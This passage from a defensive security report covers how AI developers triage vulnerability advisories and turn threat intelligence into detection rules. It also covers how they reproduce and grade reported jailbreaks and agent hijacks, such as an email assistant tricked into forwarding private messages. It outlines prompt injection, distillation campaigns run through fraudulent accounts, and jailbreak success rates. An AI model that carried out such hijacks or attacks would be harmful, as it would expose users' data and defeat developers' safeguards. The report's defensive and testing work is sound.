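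Verizon figures cited by CyberScoop give him some support. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the vulnerabilities on the exploited list in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days.

### A week's advisories at the email company

At the rate Google recorded for August 2026, about 2,400 vulnerabilities become public each week. The other figures in this example are illustrative.

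| Filter | Advisories left |
|---|---|
| Published during the week | 2,400 |
| Concern a component in the inventory | 60 |
| Affect a version the company runs | 40 |
| Vulnerable code is reachable | 16 |
| System is exposed, or attackers already exploit the flaw | 7 |
| Three-day deadline, so work starts that day | 2 |

One of the two urgent advisories concerns the gateway that passes requests to the company's model supplier. The gateway is open to the internet, and attackers already exploit the flaw, which gives them total control. The other concerns an agent tool on an internal server that outsiders cannot connect to directly. This flaw is also on the exploited list, and attackers can automate the attack and take over the machine. A rule of fixing internet-facing systems first would have delayed action on this second advisory.

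Of the other five advisories in that group, four have a 14-day deadline and one has 60 days. The nine reachable flaws that are neither exposed nor exploited can wait 60 days or until the next upgrade. The 24 flaws that affect installed versions but are in code nobody can reach can also wait, provided the company records why it thinks the code is unreachable. CISA's four factors do not include reachability, so the company is relying on its own judgement here, and this is the step most likely to be wrong.

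If the inventory covers only 80 per cent of components, it will miss 12 of the 60 matches on average. The chance of catching both urgent advisories is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Over four similar weeks, with eight urgent advisories in total, the chance of catching all eight is about 17 per cent (0.8⁸).

That calculation assumes the missing components are a random fifth of the total. They are more likely to be recent experiments and forgotten test servers, which often have weak access controls and no owner. If the missing fifth accounted for half of the urgent flaws, the company would miss about one a week. Its weekly figures would also look too good, because flaws in unlisted components never appear as overdue.

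### Patching, isolating and looking for earlier compromise

The usual response to an advisory is to install the fixed version. But a new version of model-serving software may also format prompts differently or change how the model's output is produced, and either change could weaken an existing safeguard. The company should run a short set of its usual safety tests before releasing the update. If the deadline leaves no time for a longer set, it should run that afterwards.

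If a flaw has no patch, or the company cannot install the patch in time, the company can isolate the affected component. It might take the server off the internet, require a login, switch off the affected feature or remove the assistant's permission to call the tool. Each measure needs an end date, because a temporary block can otherwise stay in place for years while the flaw remains unfixed.

A patch stops new break-ins through that flaw but does nothing about an attacker who is already inside. For the most urgent cases, CISA recommends a timetable that starts when a vulnerability joins the exploited list. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the stages:

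- Within 2 hours, find out which systems are affected, call in the response team and set up a way to communicate that does not depend on those systems.
- Between 2 and 24 hours, save the evidence that would vanish when a machine is switched off, then apply the patch.
- Between 6 and 24 hours, begin to contain the affected systems, without destroying evidence or alerting the attacker too soon.
- Between 24 and 48 hours, examine the evidence for unauthorised access, movement to other systems and stolen data.
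- Between 48 and 72 hours, write a report with a timeline, the findings and the next steps.

Patching and restarting a machine before investigating can erase the contents of its memory, which may be the only trace of the attack.

The last task is to replace every credential that the component could read. This is especially important for AI gateways, because they hold keys to outside models and handle users' private prompts. The company should create the new keys on a machine it trusts and install them only after it has removed the attacker, who may otherwise steal them too. It should then cancel the old keys and search the logs for any unexpected use of them.

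### Two compromised packages at OpenAI

Some advisories concern genuine packages that attackers have inserted malicious code into. Anyone who ran the bad version has to assume a break-in, so they need to search for damage before making any decision about patching. OpenAI published accounts of two such cases in the spring of 2026.

Axios is an open-source library with more than 100 million downloads a week. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that attackers took over the account of one of its lead maintainers and published malicious versions. These were available for three hours, according to CPO Magazine, and an automated OpenAI process downloaded one in that time. The second case involved TanStack, another widely used open-source library.

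| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | The process that signs OpenAI's Mac applications downloads and runs the malicious Axios version |
| 10 April | OpenAI publishes its account and asks Mac users to update |
| 8 May | Date OpenAI set for cancelling the old signing certificate |
| 13 May | OpenAI reports that the TanStack attack reached two employees' devices |
| 12 June | Date OpenAI set for cancelling the next certificate |

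The signing process had access to the certificate that proves an application comes from OpenAI. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes from the order and timing of events that the attackers probably did not obtain the certificate. OpenAI replaced it anyway. This was the right decision, because a stolen certificate could make malicious software look like a genuine OpenAI product, while replacing it mainly required users to install an update.

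OpenAI also hired an outside forensics firm, checked past uses of the certificate and released new versions of its Mac applications. It delayed cancelling the old certificate because doing so at once could have stopped people from installing or opening applications they already relied on. In the meantime, it worked with Apple to block the approval of new software under that certificate and gave users about a month to update. It promised to cancel the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse. Users who overrode their computer's warnings still faced some risk.

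OpenAI traced the problem to two settings. The process referred to an outside component by a movable label, which can point to new code without notice, instead of an identifier fixed to one exact version. It also accepted new packages as soon as they were published. A setting called minimumReleaseAge makes the package manager wait before installing a new release, and even a one-day wait would have been longer than the three hours the bad Axios versions were available.

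OpenAI was still introducing these protections across the company when the TanStack attack happened. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) acknowledges that the two affected devices did not yet have the settings that would have prevented the download. This time the attackers stole some credentials from code repositories that also held signing certificates for several operating systems. OpenAI isolated the devices, ended sessions on the affected accounts, replaced all credentials in those repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It reported no evidence of access to customer data or of later misuse of the credentials.

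Developers need to track what share of devices a fix has reached, as well as its completion date. If OpenAI had protected 95 per cent (an illustrative number) of its devices by May, an attacker would still have needed to compromise only one of the rest. Devices with access to signing certificates should have been among the first to get the new settings.

Both accounts are franker than most companies' statements, particularly about causes. But OpenAI does not name the firm that investigated, and it does not say when it learned of either attack or how long containment took, so outsiders cannot judge how fast it responded.

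A package manager that blocks everything published in the past week will also block an urgent security patch. The company needs a quick way to approve a specific version after someone has compared it with the advisory. Otherwise, the waiting period that protects it against malicious updates will make it miss three-day deadlines.

### When the vendor disputes the advisory

Ray, maintained by the company Anyscale, is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across many machines. In 2023 security researchers reported that anyone who could connect to a Ray cluster's job interface could run code on the cluster without logging in. Anyscale fixed several other flaws reported at about the same time but disputed this one, CVE-2023-48022. It argued that Ray was meant to run inside a closed, trusted network and that whoever set up the cluster was responsible for preventing unauthorized access.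 The CVE entry was labeled "disputed".

In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters since at least September 2023, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers took credentials and used the expensive machines to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo argued that the "disputed" label had helped to hide the problem, because many scanning tools did not warn about disputed entries. Anyscale then released a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to outsiders, and Ray later gained an optional login token. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign that used the same weakness.

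Anyscale was partly right, since a cluster on a properly closed network was not open to this attack. But many users had not closed their networks, so they were at risk whether or not the behaviour counted as a bug. A company should therefore ask the same four questions about a disputed advisory as about any other. A Ray cluster on the open internet is exposed, attackers can automate the attack, and a successful attack gives them total control. Under CISA's table, those answers lead to a three-day deadline even if the flaw is not on the exploited list.

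### Why there is less time to act

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The group recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The number of exploited vulnerabilities that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the same eight months.

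Google has seen attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. The true share is probably higher, because some attacks go unseen and attackers had little time to exploit flaws disclosed in August. According to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026), Google's researchers also caution that a single busy campaign can shift the monthly figures. Even so, a company that treated all 10,740 vulnerabilities as equally urgent would put nearly all its effort into flaws that nobody attacks.

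Most of the growth appears to come from flaws that vendors had already disclosed. Attacks on flaws unknown to the vendor rose more slowly, from an average of 8 a month to 11. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to compare a patch with the older code, work out what the patch fixes and build an attack. However, the researchers' counts cannot show what tools the attackers used.

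Some attacks come quickly. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week. A company that patches every two weeks could have been too late to stop any of them.

AI also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret until a patch exists. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic gives no figure for how often this happens, but it has shortened most of the deadlines it sets when it reports bugs in other people's software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* compares the old and new terms.

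| Stage | Old policy | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to publication, high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Report to publication, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| No reply from the maintainer, so Anthropic contacts an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Patch to full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publication if attackers already exploit the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

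Reports already open on 1 January keep their old deadlines. Anthropic will agree on a different schedule where a quick fix is impossible, for example in critical infrastructure or when an internet standard has to change first. The policy does not cover AI findings that no person has reviewed.

For companies that use the software, the wait between the patch and the full technical details matters most. Verizon's median of 43 days for a full fix is just under the old 45-day wait. Under the new policy, a company that took 43 days from the release of the patch would run vulnerable software for almost two weeks after the details became public. Anthropic's reasoning is still sound if attackers can work out the details from the patch, because a longer wait would then mostly keep information from defenders.

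### Coordinating fixes across many organisations

A deadline between one finder and one maintainer does not work well when a flaw affects thousands of products. OpenAI has proposed a plan for these cases, based on a two-month effort to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The security company Calif found one of the flaws with an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, found the same flaw independently. This is the sort of rediscovery that worries Anthropic. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

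1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the bug and build a fix. They also use advanced models to look for ways around the fix and for similar bugs.
2. Selected organisations get early notice, so that they can adapt the fix to older versions or prepare filters that block attacks.
3. The group informs government bodies, which in the PHP case included CISA and international partners.
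4. When the plans are firm, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

Maintainers ultimately decide who gets early notice. They consider how many others an organisation protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep the information secret. An AI developer that serves many customers could improve its chances of getting early notice by naming a security contact in advance and working out how long an emergency update takes.

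The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations given early notice. If each had, for illustration, a 1 per cent chance of leaking, telling 10 would create about a 10 per cent chance of a leak, and telling 40 about a 33 per cent chance. OpenAI would review the schedule after a leak, an attack or a public patch that reveals the flaw. It has asked for views on how long the secrecy should last, so its plan does not yet have a fixed deadline like Anthropic's.

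The US government has set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI finds. The White House announced it on 14 July 2026, and participation is voluntary, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it. Its tasks are to confirm findings, decide which matter most, help distribute patches and coordinate scanning so that groups do not repeat each other's work.

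The part in operation so far is narrower. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes a tool that takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Valid reports then go to VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to coordinate disclosure. Gold Eagle does not replace a company's own reporting channel, and companies should still report an active attack through the usual incident channels. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

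Companies should also check their legal position before they share anything. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about threats. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, so companies need to check whether Congress has renewed it and whether it covers what Gold Eagle does.

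None of these schemes adds people to write patches. Many of the packages that AI systems use have only a few maintainers, some of them volunteers. Suppose two volunteers each give a project five hours a week, and each report takes four hours to confirm, fix and test (illustrative figures again). Thirty serious reports would take them 12 weeks. They could just meet a 90-day deadline, but with a 30-day deadline, about two-thirds of the flaws would still be unfixed when Anthropic published them.

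Anthropic is aware of the problem and agrees a workable pace with maintainers before it sends a large batch of reports. It includes a patch or workaround where it can, and offers some projects free scanning and free access to its models. But it still holds serious reports that have passed its 90-day limit. Maintainers who could not meet that limit may find 30 days impossible, whatever guidance comes with the report. AI developers that depend on a package benefit directly from giving its maintainers staff or money, because otherwise they could receive an advisory without a patch.

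### What ISO and ETSI require

Two sets of standards cover this work. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security, and companies can have an auditor certify that they meet it. Two of the controls in its 2022 edition apply here:

- Control 5.7 requires an organisation to collect and analyse information about security threats, so that it produces threat intelligence.
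- Control 8.8 requires it to obtain information about technical vulnerabilities in the systems it uses, evaluate its own exposure and take appropriate measures.

The controls set no deadlines. An auditor can ask for evidence that the company follows its own process, but the company decides how fast that process should be. A customer who sees a certificate should therefore ask what the company's patch deadlines are and what share of them it met.

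The European standards body ETSI published a security baseline specifically for AI in 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and has since turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The baseline requires developers and operators to keep a full inventory of their assets and how those assets depend on each other, and to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Developers must provide security updates where possible and tell operators about them. When an update is not possible, which can happen when the flaw is in the model itself, developers must have a plan for reducing the risk.

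ETSI also recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update to an AI system as a new version of the model and repeat their security tests. Like ISO, ETSI lets developers set their own deadlines.

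## Turning threat intelligence into detection rules and tests

Unlike a security advisory, threat intelligence rarely comes with a patch, so each developer must work out what to look for in its own logs and what to test. A company can collect and analyse this intelligence, as ISO/IEC 27001 control 5.7 requires, without changing any safeguards.

### Indicators and methods of attack

An indicator is a specific trace of an attacker, such as a network address, an account name or the hash (checksum) of a malicious file. A method of attack is how the attacker works, for example by spreading requests over many accounts so that none of them looks unusually active. Indicators go out of date quickly because an attacker can rent a new address in minutes and change a file's hash by altering one character. Attackers change their methods less often because a new method takes planning and often new tools.

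Knowing attackers' methods is more useful for countering misuse of a model than knowing indicators such as specific accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its Claude models through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own models, but Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms of service. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They used services that resell access to Claude, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

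The campaigns used very large numbers of similar prompts, all aimed at a few valuable skills such as coding. This pattern was more stable than a list of banned accounts, which would have gone out of date almost immediately. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would not stand out for a busy business customer, so Anthropic had to compare accounts with each other to find the campaigns.

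Indicators can still show whether a known attacker has already been active on a developer's system, and some link accounts that look unrelated. For instance, the accounts Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods. Developers should use indicators to search past records and block current attacks, but base longer-lasting rules and tests on attackers' methods. Each indicator also needs an expiry date, because an innocent customer may later receive a network address that an attacker has given up.

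### Where the intelligence comes from

Security companies and Google's threat researchers mostly report on attacks against the software around a model. Their reports cover which vulnerabilities attackers exploit, what malware they install and which addresses they use. Some also describe methods that an AI developer can test directly, such as prompt injection against agent tools, which Google has reported attackers using. But these researchers rarely see what people type into another company's model.

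AI developers can see how people misuse their products, and some publish reports on it. Anthropic has published an account of distillation, and OpenAI publishes threat intelligence reports, which the Frontier Model Forum has used to brief researchers at other member companies. Misuse reports are a good source of methods, but they cover only the cases the developer caught, so they are a poor guide to how common misuse is.

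MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems mentioned earlier, sorts attacks by the attacker's aim and technique, and includes case studies. Companies that use its labels can tell whether they are describing the same attack. MITRE also runs a scheme in which organisations submit incidents in confidence and contributors receive anonymised details. Anonymity encourages companies to report embarrassing incidents, but makes it harder for recipients to judge a report's reliability.

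CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) gives advice on what to share with the US government. It has one checklist for routine sharing, which covers malicious activity, trends and forthcoming publications, and another for a particular incident or vulnerability. The second checklist is also a good set of questions to ask about any threat report that arrives:

- Did the sender observe the activity directly or hear about it from another organisation?
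- Is the activity confirmed as malicious or only suspicious?
- When was each address or domain in use?
- Which model and version did the attack affect, and which outside systems could the model reach?
- What was the attacker's prompt, and how did the model respond?
- Is the information new, or has someone already published it?

The playbook does not cover AI safety topics such as risks to life and health. A developer that finds a user seeking help with a biological weapon therefore needs another way to warn people.

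The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers some of these risks. The Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed it in March 2025. They may share information about flaws in models, including jailbreaks, about threats, such as details of attackers, and about worrying capabilities, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use the information to improve detection, build safety evaluations, strengthen safeguards or create training data that corrects a known weakness, among other safety and security purposes.

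### What companies have shared so far

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged safety protocols, collections of jailbreaks and information about security vulnerabilities. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets of biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. These datasets turn intelligence directly into tests, because a member can run the same prompts against its own model.

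The companies have also shared information about distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to help detect it.

Very little of this is public. The Frontier Model Forum says sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but names none. The full agreement is not public either, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot check how the Forum enforces it.

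Anthropic's distillation case comes closest to being a public example of outside intelligence changing a safeguard. Industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, and in some cases they corroborated Anthropic's conclusions about who was responsible. Anthropic built classifiers and other tools to recognise distillation attacks, and tightened checks on the types of account that attackers most often abused. It also sent technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. But Anthropic does not say that its partners' information led to any of these safeguards, and the other evidence it lists appears to come from its own records. The case shows that outside intelligence can support a developer's findings, which is a weaker claim than the Forum's.

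### From a published report to a working rule

Suppose the company that supplies the model behind the email assistant reads Anthropic's report. The supplier's figures here are illustrative.

1. Check the claim. Anthropic could observe the traffic itself, so it is a good source on how the accounts behaved. It is harder for outsiders to confirm who ran them, and TechInformed reported that none of the three accused companies had responded publicly when its article appeared. The supplier does not need to settle this, because a rule that detects the pattern will work whoever is responsible.
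2. Map it to a known method. ATLAS includes a technique for extracting a model through its programming interface. Under that label, staff write down what they could observe in their own system: many accounts, common payment details, coordinated timing and similar prompts on one narrow subject. They then check whether an existing rule already covers these signs.
3. Search past logs. In the last 90 days of records, staff find 40 groups of accounts that fit the description. Closer inspection shows that 31 are innocent, mostly university classes and businesses whose employees use the same prompt template. The other 9 look like distillation. If the supplier kept logs for only 30 days, it would miss any campaign that had ended before then.
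4. Write a detection rule. The innocent groups show that similar prompts are not enough, so the rule also requires coordinated timing and a payment method used by supposedly unrelated customers. The supplier runs the rule for two weeks without acting on its alarms, and staff check how many are real.
5. Add tests to the evaluation set, the standard collection of cases that the supplier runs before each release. Staff create artificial traffic that imitates the 9 suspicious groups, and some variants with different wording and timing. They also imitate the 31 innocent groups, because otherwise a later change could start blocking university classes without anyone noticing. The people who adjust the rule do not see all the variants, so they cannot tune it to the test.
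6. Update the threat model, the document that sets out who might attack the system, what they want and how they might do it. The old version assumed that banning an account would stop the attacker. The new one assumes that the attacker will return with another account. Anthropic also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release, so the supplier schedules extra monitoring after each launch.

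Most threat reports do not justify all this work. The email company does not sell general access to a model, so it could read the same report, record why the threat hardly applies and stop there. The supplier should also name an owner for the new rule and review it every few months, because methods also change, though more slowly than indicators.

### Why most alarms are false

The email company's classifier flagged far more innocent messages than attacks, and a detector for malicious conversations has the same problem. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations are malicious, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the others. Because harmless conversations outnumber malicious ones by almost 100,000 to 1, it will raise about 90 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, and fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms will be real.

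An ordinary test can hide this problem. In a test with 500 malicious and 500 harmless conversations, the same detector would raise about 450 true alarms and probably no false ones. Developers therefore need to check a random sample of alarms from live traffic to estimate what share of them are true.

If the company banned users automatically after each alarm, nearly all the bans would be mistakes. Human review avoids this, but at five minutes per alarm, it would take one person about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks. The reviewer would also have to read about 10,000 private conversations that contain nothing malicious.

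A company can reduce reviewers' work by sending them only the conversations that two detectors both flag. Suppose the second detector catches 80 per cent of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
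| First detector alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| Both detectors, with unrelated mistakes | 72 | 100 | 42% | 14 hours |
| Both detectors, when the second repeats 20% of the first one's false alarms | 72 | 2,000 | 3.5% | 173 hours |

Two classifiers that read the text of a conversation will probably make similar mistakes, such as flagging a security researcher who asks about malware. It is better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as the content of a conversation, the age of the account and an indicator from another company. A network address from a threat report may not justify a ban by itself, but it can move a conversation up the review queue.

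Requiring both signals also raises the number of malicious conversations the company misses from 10 to 28. The company can limit this loss by first reviewing the conversations that both detectors flagged and then a random sample of those that only one flagged.

Counting alarms by account can help even more. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 500,000 accounts with 20 conversations each, and five of those accounts produce all 100 malicious conversations. If the company reviews only accounts with at least three alarms from the first detector, it will almost certainly catch all five and flag, on average, less than one innocent account. This assumes that false alarms occur at random, but someone who teaches computer security may set off the detector every day, so a person should still review each flagged account before the company closes it.

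An attacker could avoid this rule by having one malicious conversation on each of 100 accounts. The networks Anthropic described spread their traffic similarly. To catch them, the company has to group accounts by payment method, timing or other links before it counts the alarms.

### Legal protection for sharing

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits lawsuits and regulatory action over shared threat information and exempts that information from public records requests.

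Congress has renewed the Act, but only until 11 December 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate had not begun to debate its own version by early November. On 3 December the Senate majority leader was still negotiating a package that might include the defence bill, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026).

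The Act has already lapsed twice, during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and briefly in early 2026. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* notes that the renewal signed in February 2026 applied retroactively, but a company deciding what to share during a lapse cannot count on Congress to do that again. A security executive quoted in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) said some organisations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry groups have told Congress that Gold Eagle also depends on the Act.

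Even when in force, the Act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". CISA confirms that information about AI is protected only if it fits one of those definitions. The address of a server used to break into a developer's network would probably qualify, but a description of how users get a model to give dangerous biological advice might not.

After the first lapse, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to examine their sharing arrangements. An AI developer can do this before the Act lapses by sorting the material it commonly shares into three groups: what it would share without the Act, what it would share only under the Act or a contract, and what it would never share, such as customers' private messages. If the Act lapses, staff can keep sending the first group without waiting for legal advice.

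The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if sharing a minor finding could trigger a duty to report it to a regulator. The Forum wants governments to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reports. It has an interest in lighter duties for its members, but the concern is reasonable for near misses, which companies can easily keep to themselves.

### Competition law

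AI developers are competitors, so they also have to consider whether working together could break competition law. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their statement covers technical information such as indicators and defensive measures, but not necessarily agreements about how fast to develop AI or when to release a model.

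Sharing information about distillation is more delicate because the suspected attackers are competitors. If developers exchange signs of a campaign and each decides how to respond, they are doing something close to what the 2014 statement describes. If they agreed on which companies to refuse as customers, they could appear to be shutting out rivals. Developers should therefore share the evidence but not prices or business plans, and decide separately whom to ban.

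Companies have little other guidance. The US government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article published that month. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill meant to stop competition law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

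Officials are less convinced that AI companies need special treatment. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said he would be deeply sceptical of an antitrust exemption because he thinks it could protect large AI companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September 2026 that the government was considering an update to the 2014 guidance. He offered to meet any developer with a concern, but Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that none had asked to meet. The existing guidance seems sufficient for the technical information needed to write detection rules.

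### Secrecy and marketing

Attackers also read public threat reports, and they can abandon an address or account once they learn that a developer has identified it. This is a good reason for Anthropic to publish the general pattern of the distillation campaigns but send the technical indicators privately.

But smaller companies may never receive the private information. The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models. A business like the email company can instead ask its model supplier to pass on relevant warnings, and should put this in the contract.

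Readers also have reason to suspect that some threat reports are marketing, because security companies sell protection against the threats they describe. Anthropic used its distillation report to argue for restrictions on chip exports, and the companies it accused compete with it. Such interests can affect which cases a company publishes and how alarming it makes them sound.

But a company with a commercial motive can still be right, and a developer can often test its claim with little effort. If a report describes a method in enough detail, an analyst can spend a day searching the logs for it, whereas a report that says only that attackers increasingly use AI gives the analyst nothing to search for and no reason to write a rule. Misuse reports can also embarrass the companies that publish them. Anthropic had to admit that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its checks.

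Analysts should also trace each claim back to whoever first observed the attack. Five articles about Anthropic's report count as one source, but a partner that saw the same accounts on its own platform counts as a second.

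## Reproducing a reported flaw and grading its severity

Staff can test a flaw report themselves because it describes how to make the developer's own system misbehave. During triage, they need to establish whether the behaviour is real, how often it occurs, which model versions and products show it, and whether other vendors' systems have the same flaw. They then grade the flaw's severity, which helps determine how quickly the company acts and, in many bounty programmes, how much it pays.

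### Repeating the attack

The first attempts should use exactly the prompt, product, version and settings given in the report. Each attempt needs a fresh session, and a fresh account if the product draws on earlier conversations, because a model's previous answers can influence its next one. Staff should record the exact model version as well as the product name, since a developer can replace the model behind a product without renaming the product.

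OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts an agent hijack only if it works at least half the time, but the announcement does not specify a number of attempts. Suppose a tester tries a reported hijack 10 times and it works 6 times. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 31 and 83 per cent, so the tester cannot tell whether the report qualifies. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to between 50.2 and 69.1 per cent, so even the low end is just above the threshold.

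These ranges are 95 per cent Wilson intervals. If a share *p* of *n* attempts succeeded, the two ends of the interval are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. Over many tests, about 95 per cent of such intervals will contain the true rate. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly in small tests. After 10 failures in a row it gives a range of 0 to 0, as if the attack could never work, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 28 per cent.

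The closer the observed rate is to the threshold, the more attempts the tester needs. If 70 per cent of attempts succeed, about 25 are enough to show that the true rate is above half, but if 55 per cent succeed, it takes about 385. Staff should choose the number before they start, because the interval is unreliable if they check after every attempt and stop as soon as they get the result they want.

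A success threshold is a reasonable way to decide which reports to pay for, but it is a poor guide to which flaws need fixing. In the earlier email company example, the attack worked in 7 of 60 attempts, which suggests a true success rate of between 6 and 22 per cent. That is far below OpenAI's threshold, yet the company expected the attack to cause 24 leaks a day. An attacker can also keep trying. If each email has a 12 per cent chance of working and the attempts are independent, sending 15 emails to the same person gives an 85 per cent chance of at least one success.

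For the same reason, a published success rate means little without the number of tries. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, gives the chance that safeguards against chemical misuse fail within one attempt. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon it is 5.7 per cent. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. The tracker's prompt injection results already allow for 15 attacks, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

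### Finding out which systems have the flaw

Once staff have reproduced the flaw, they should repeat the test on other versions and products. The results below are illustrative.

| System tested | Successes in 60 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant, current model version | 7 | 6–22% |
| Email assistant, previous model version | 0 | 0–6% |
| Supplier's model in a bare test program | 9 | 8–26% |
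| Another vendor's model in the same assistant | 3 | 2–14% |

The flaw was probably introduced with the current model version. If both versions were equally vulnerable, a split as uneven as 7 to 0 would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. The attack works without the email company's instructions and software, so the supplier needs to know about it. The other vendor's model has the flaw too. Its rate looks lower, but the intervals overlap too much to call it safer.

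Staff cannot assume that a flaw in one vendor's model is present or absent in another's. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test of four leading models with the same 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 attacks built with expert guidance. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons. It found 448 on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's prompt injection attacks succeeded within 15 tries in 2.3 per cent of cases for the best model and 94.3 per cent for the worst.

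FAR.AI's three-quarters is a share of different requests, while OpenAI's half is a share of repeated attempts. If a reporter claims an 80 per cent success rate, staff should ask which kind it is. A jailbreak that works on 80 different requests is much broader than one that works 80 times on the same request.

### Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

Staff can usually tell whether an agent hijack worked by checking what the agent did. If the email assistant forwards a private message to the tester's second account, the attack worked. A jailbreak that produces text is harder to judge, because a reply can look cooperative without containing anything useful to an attacker.

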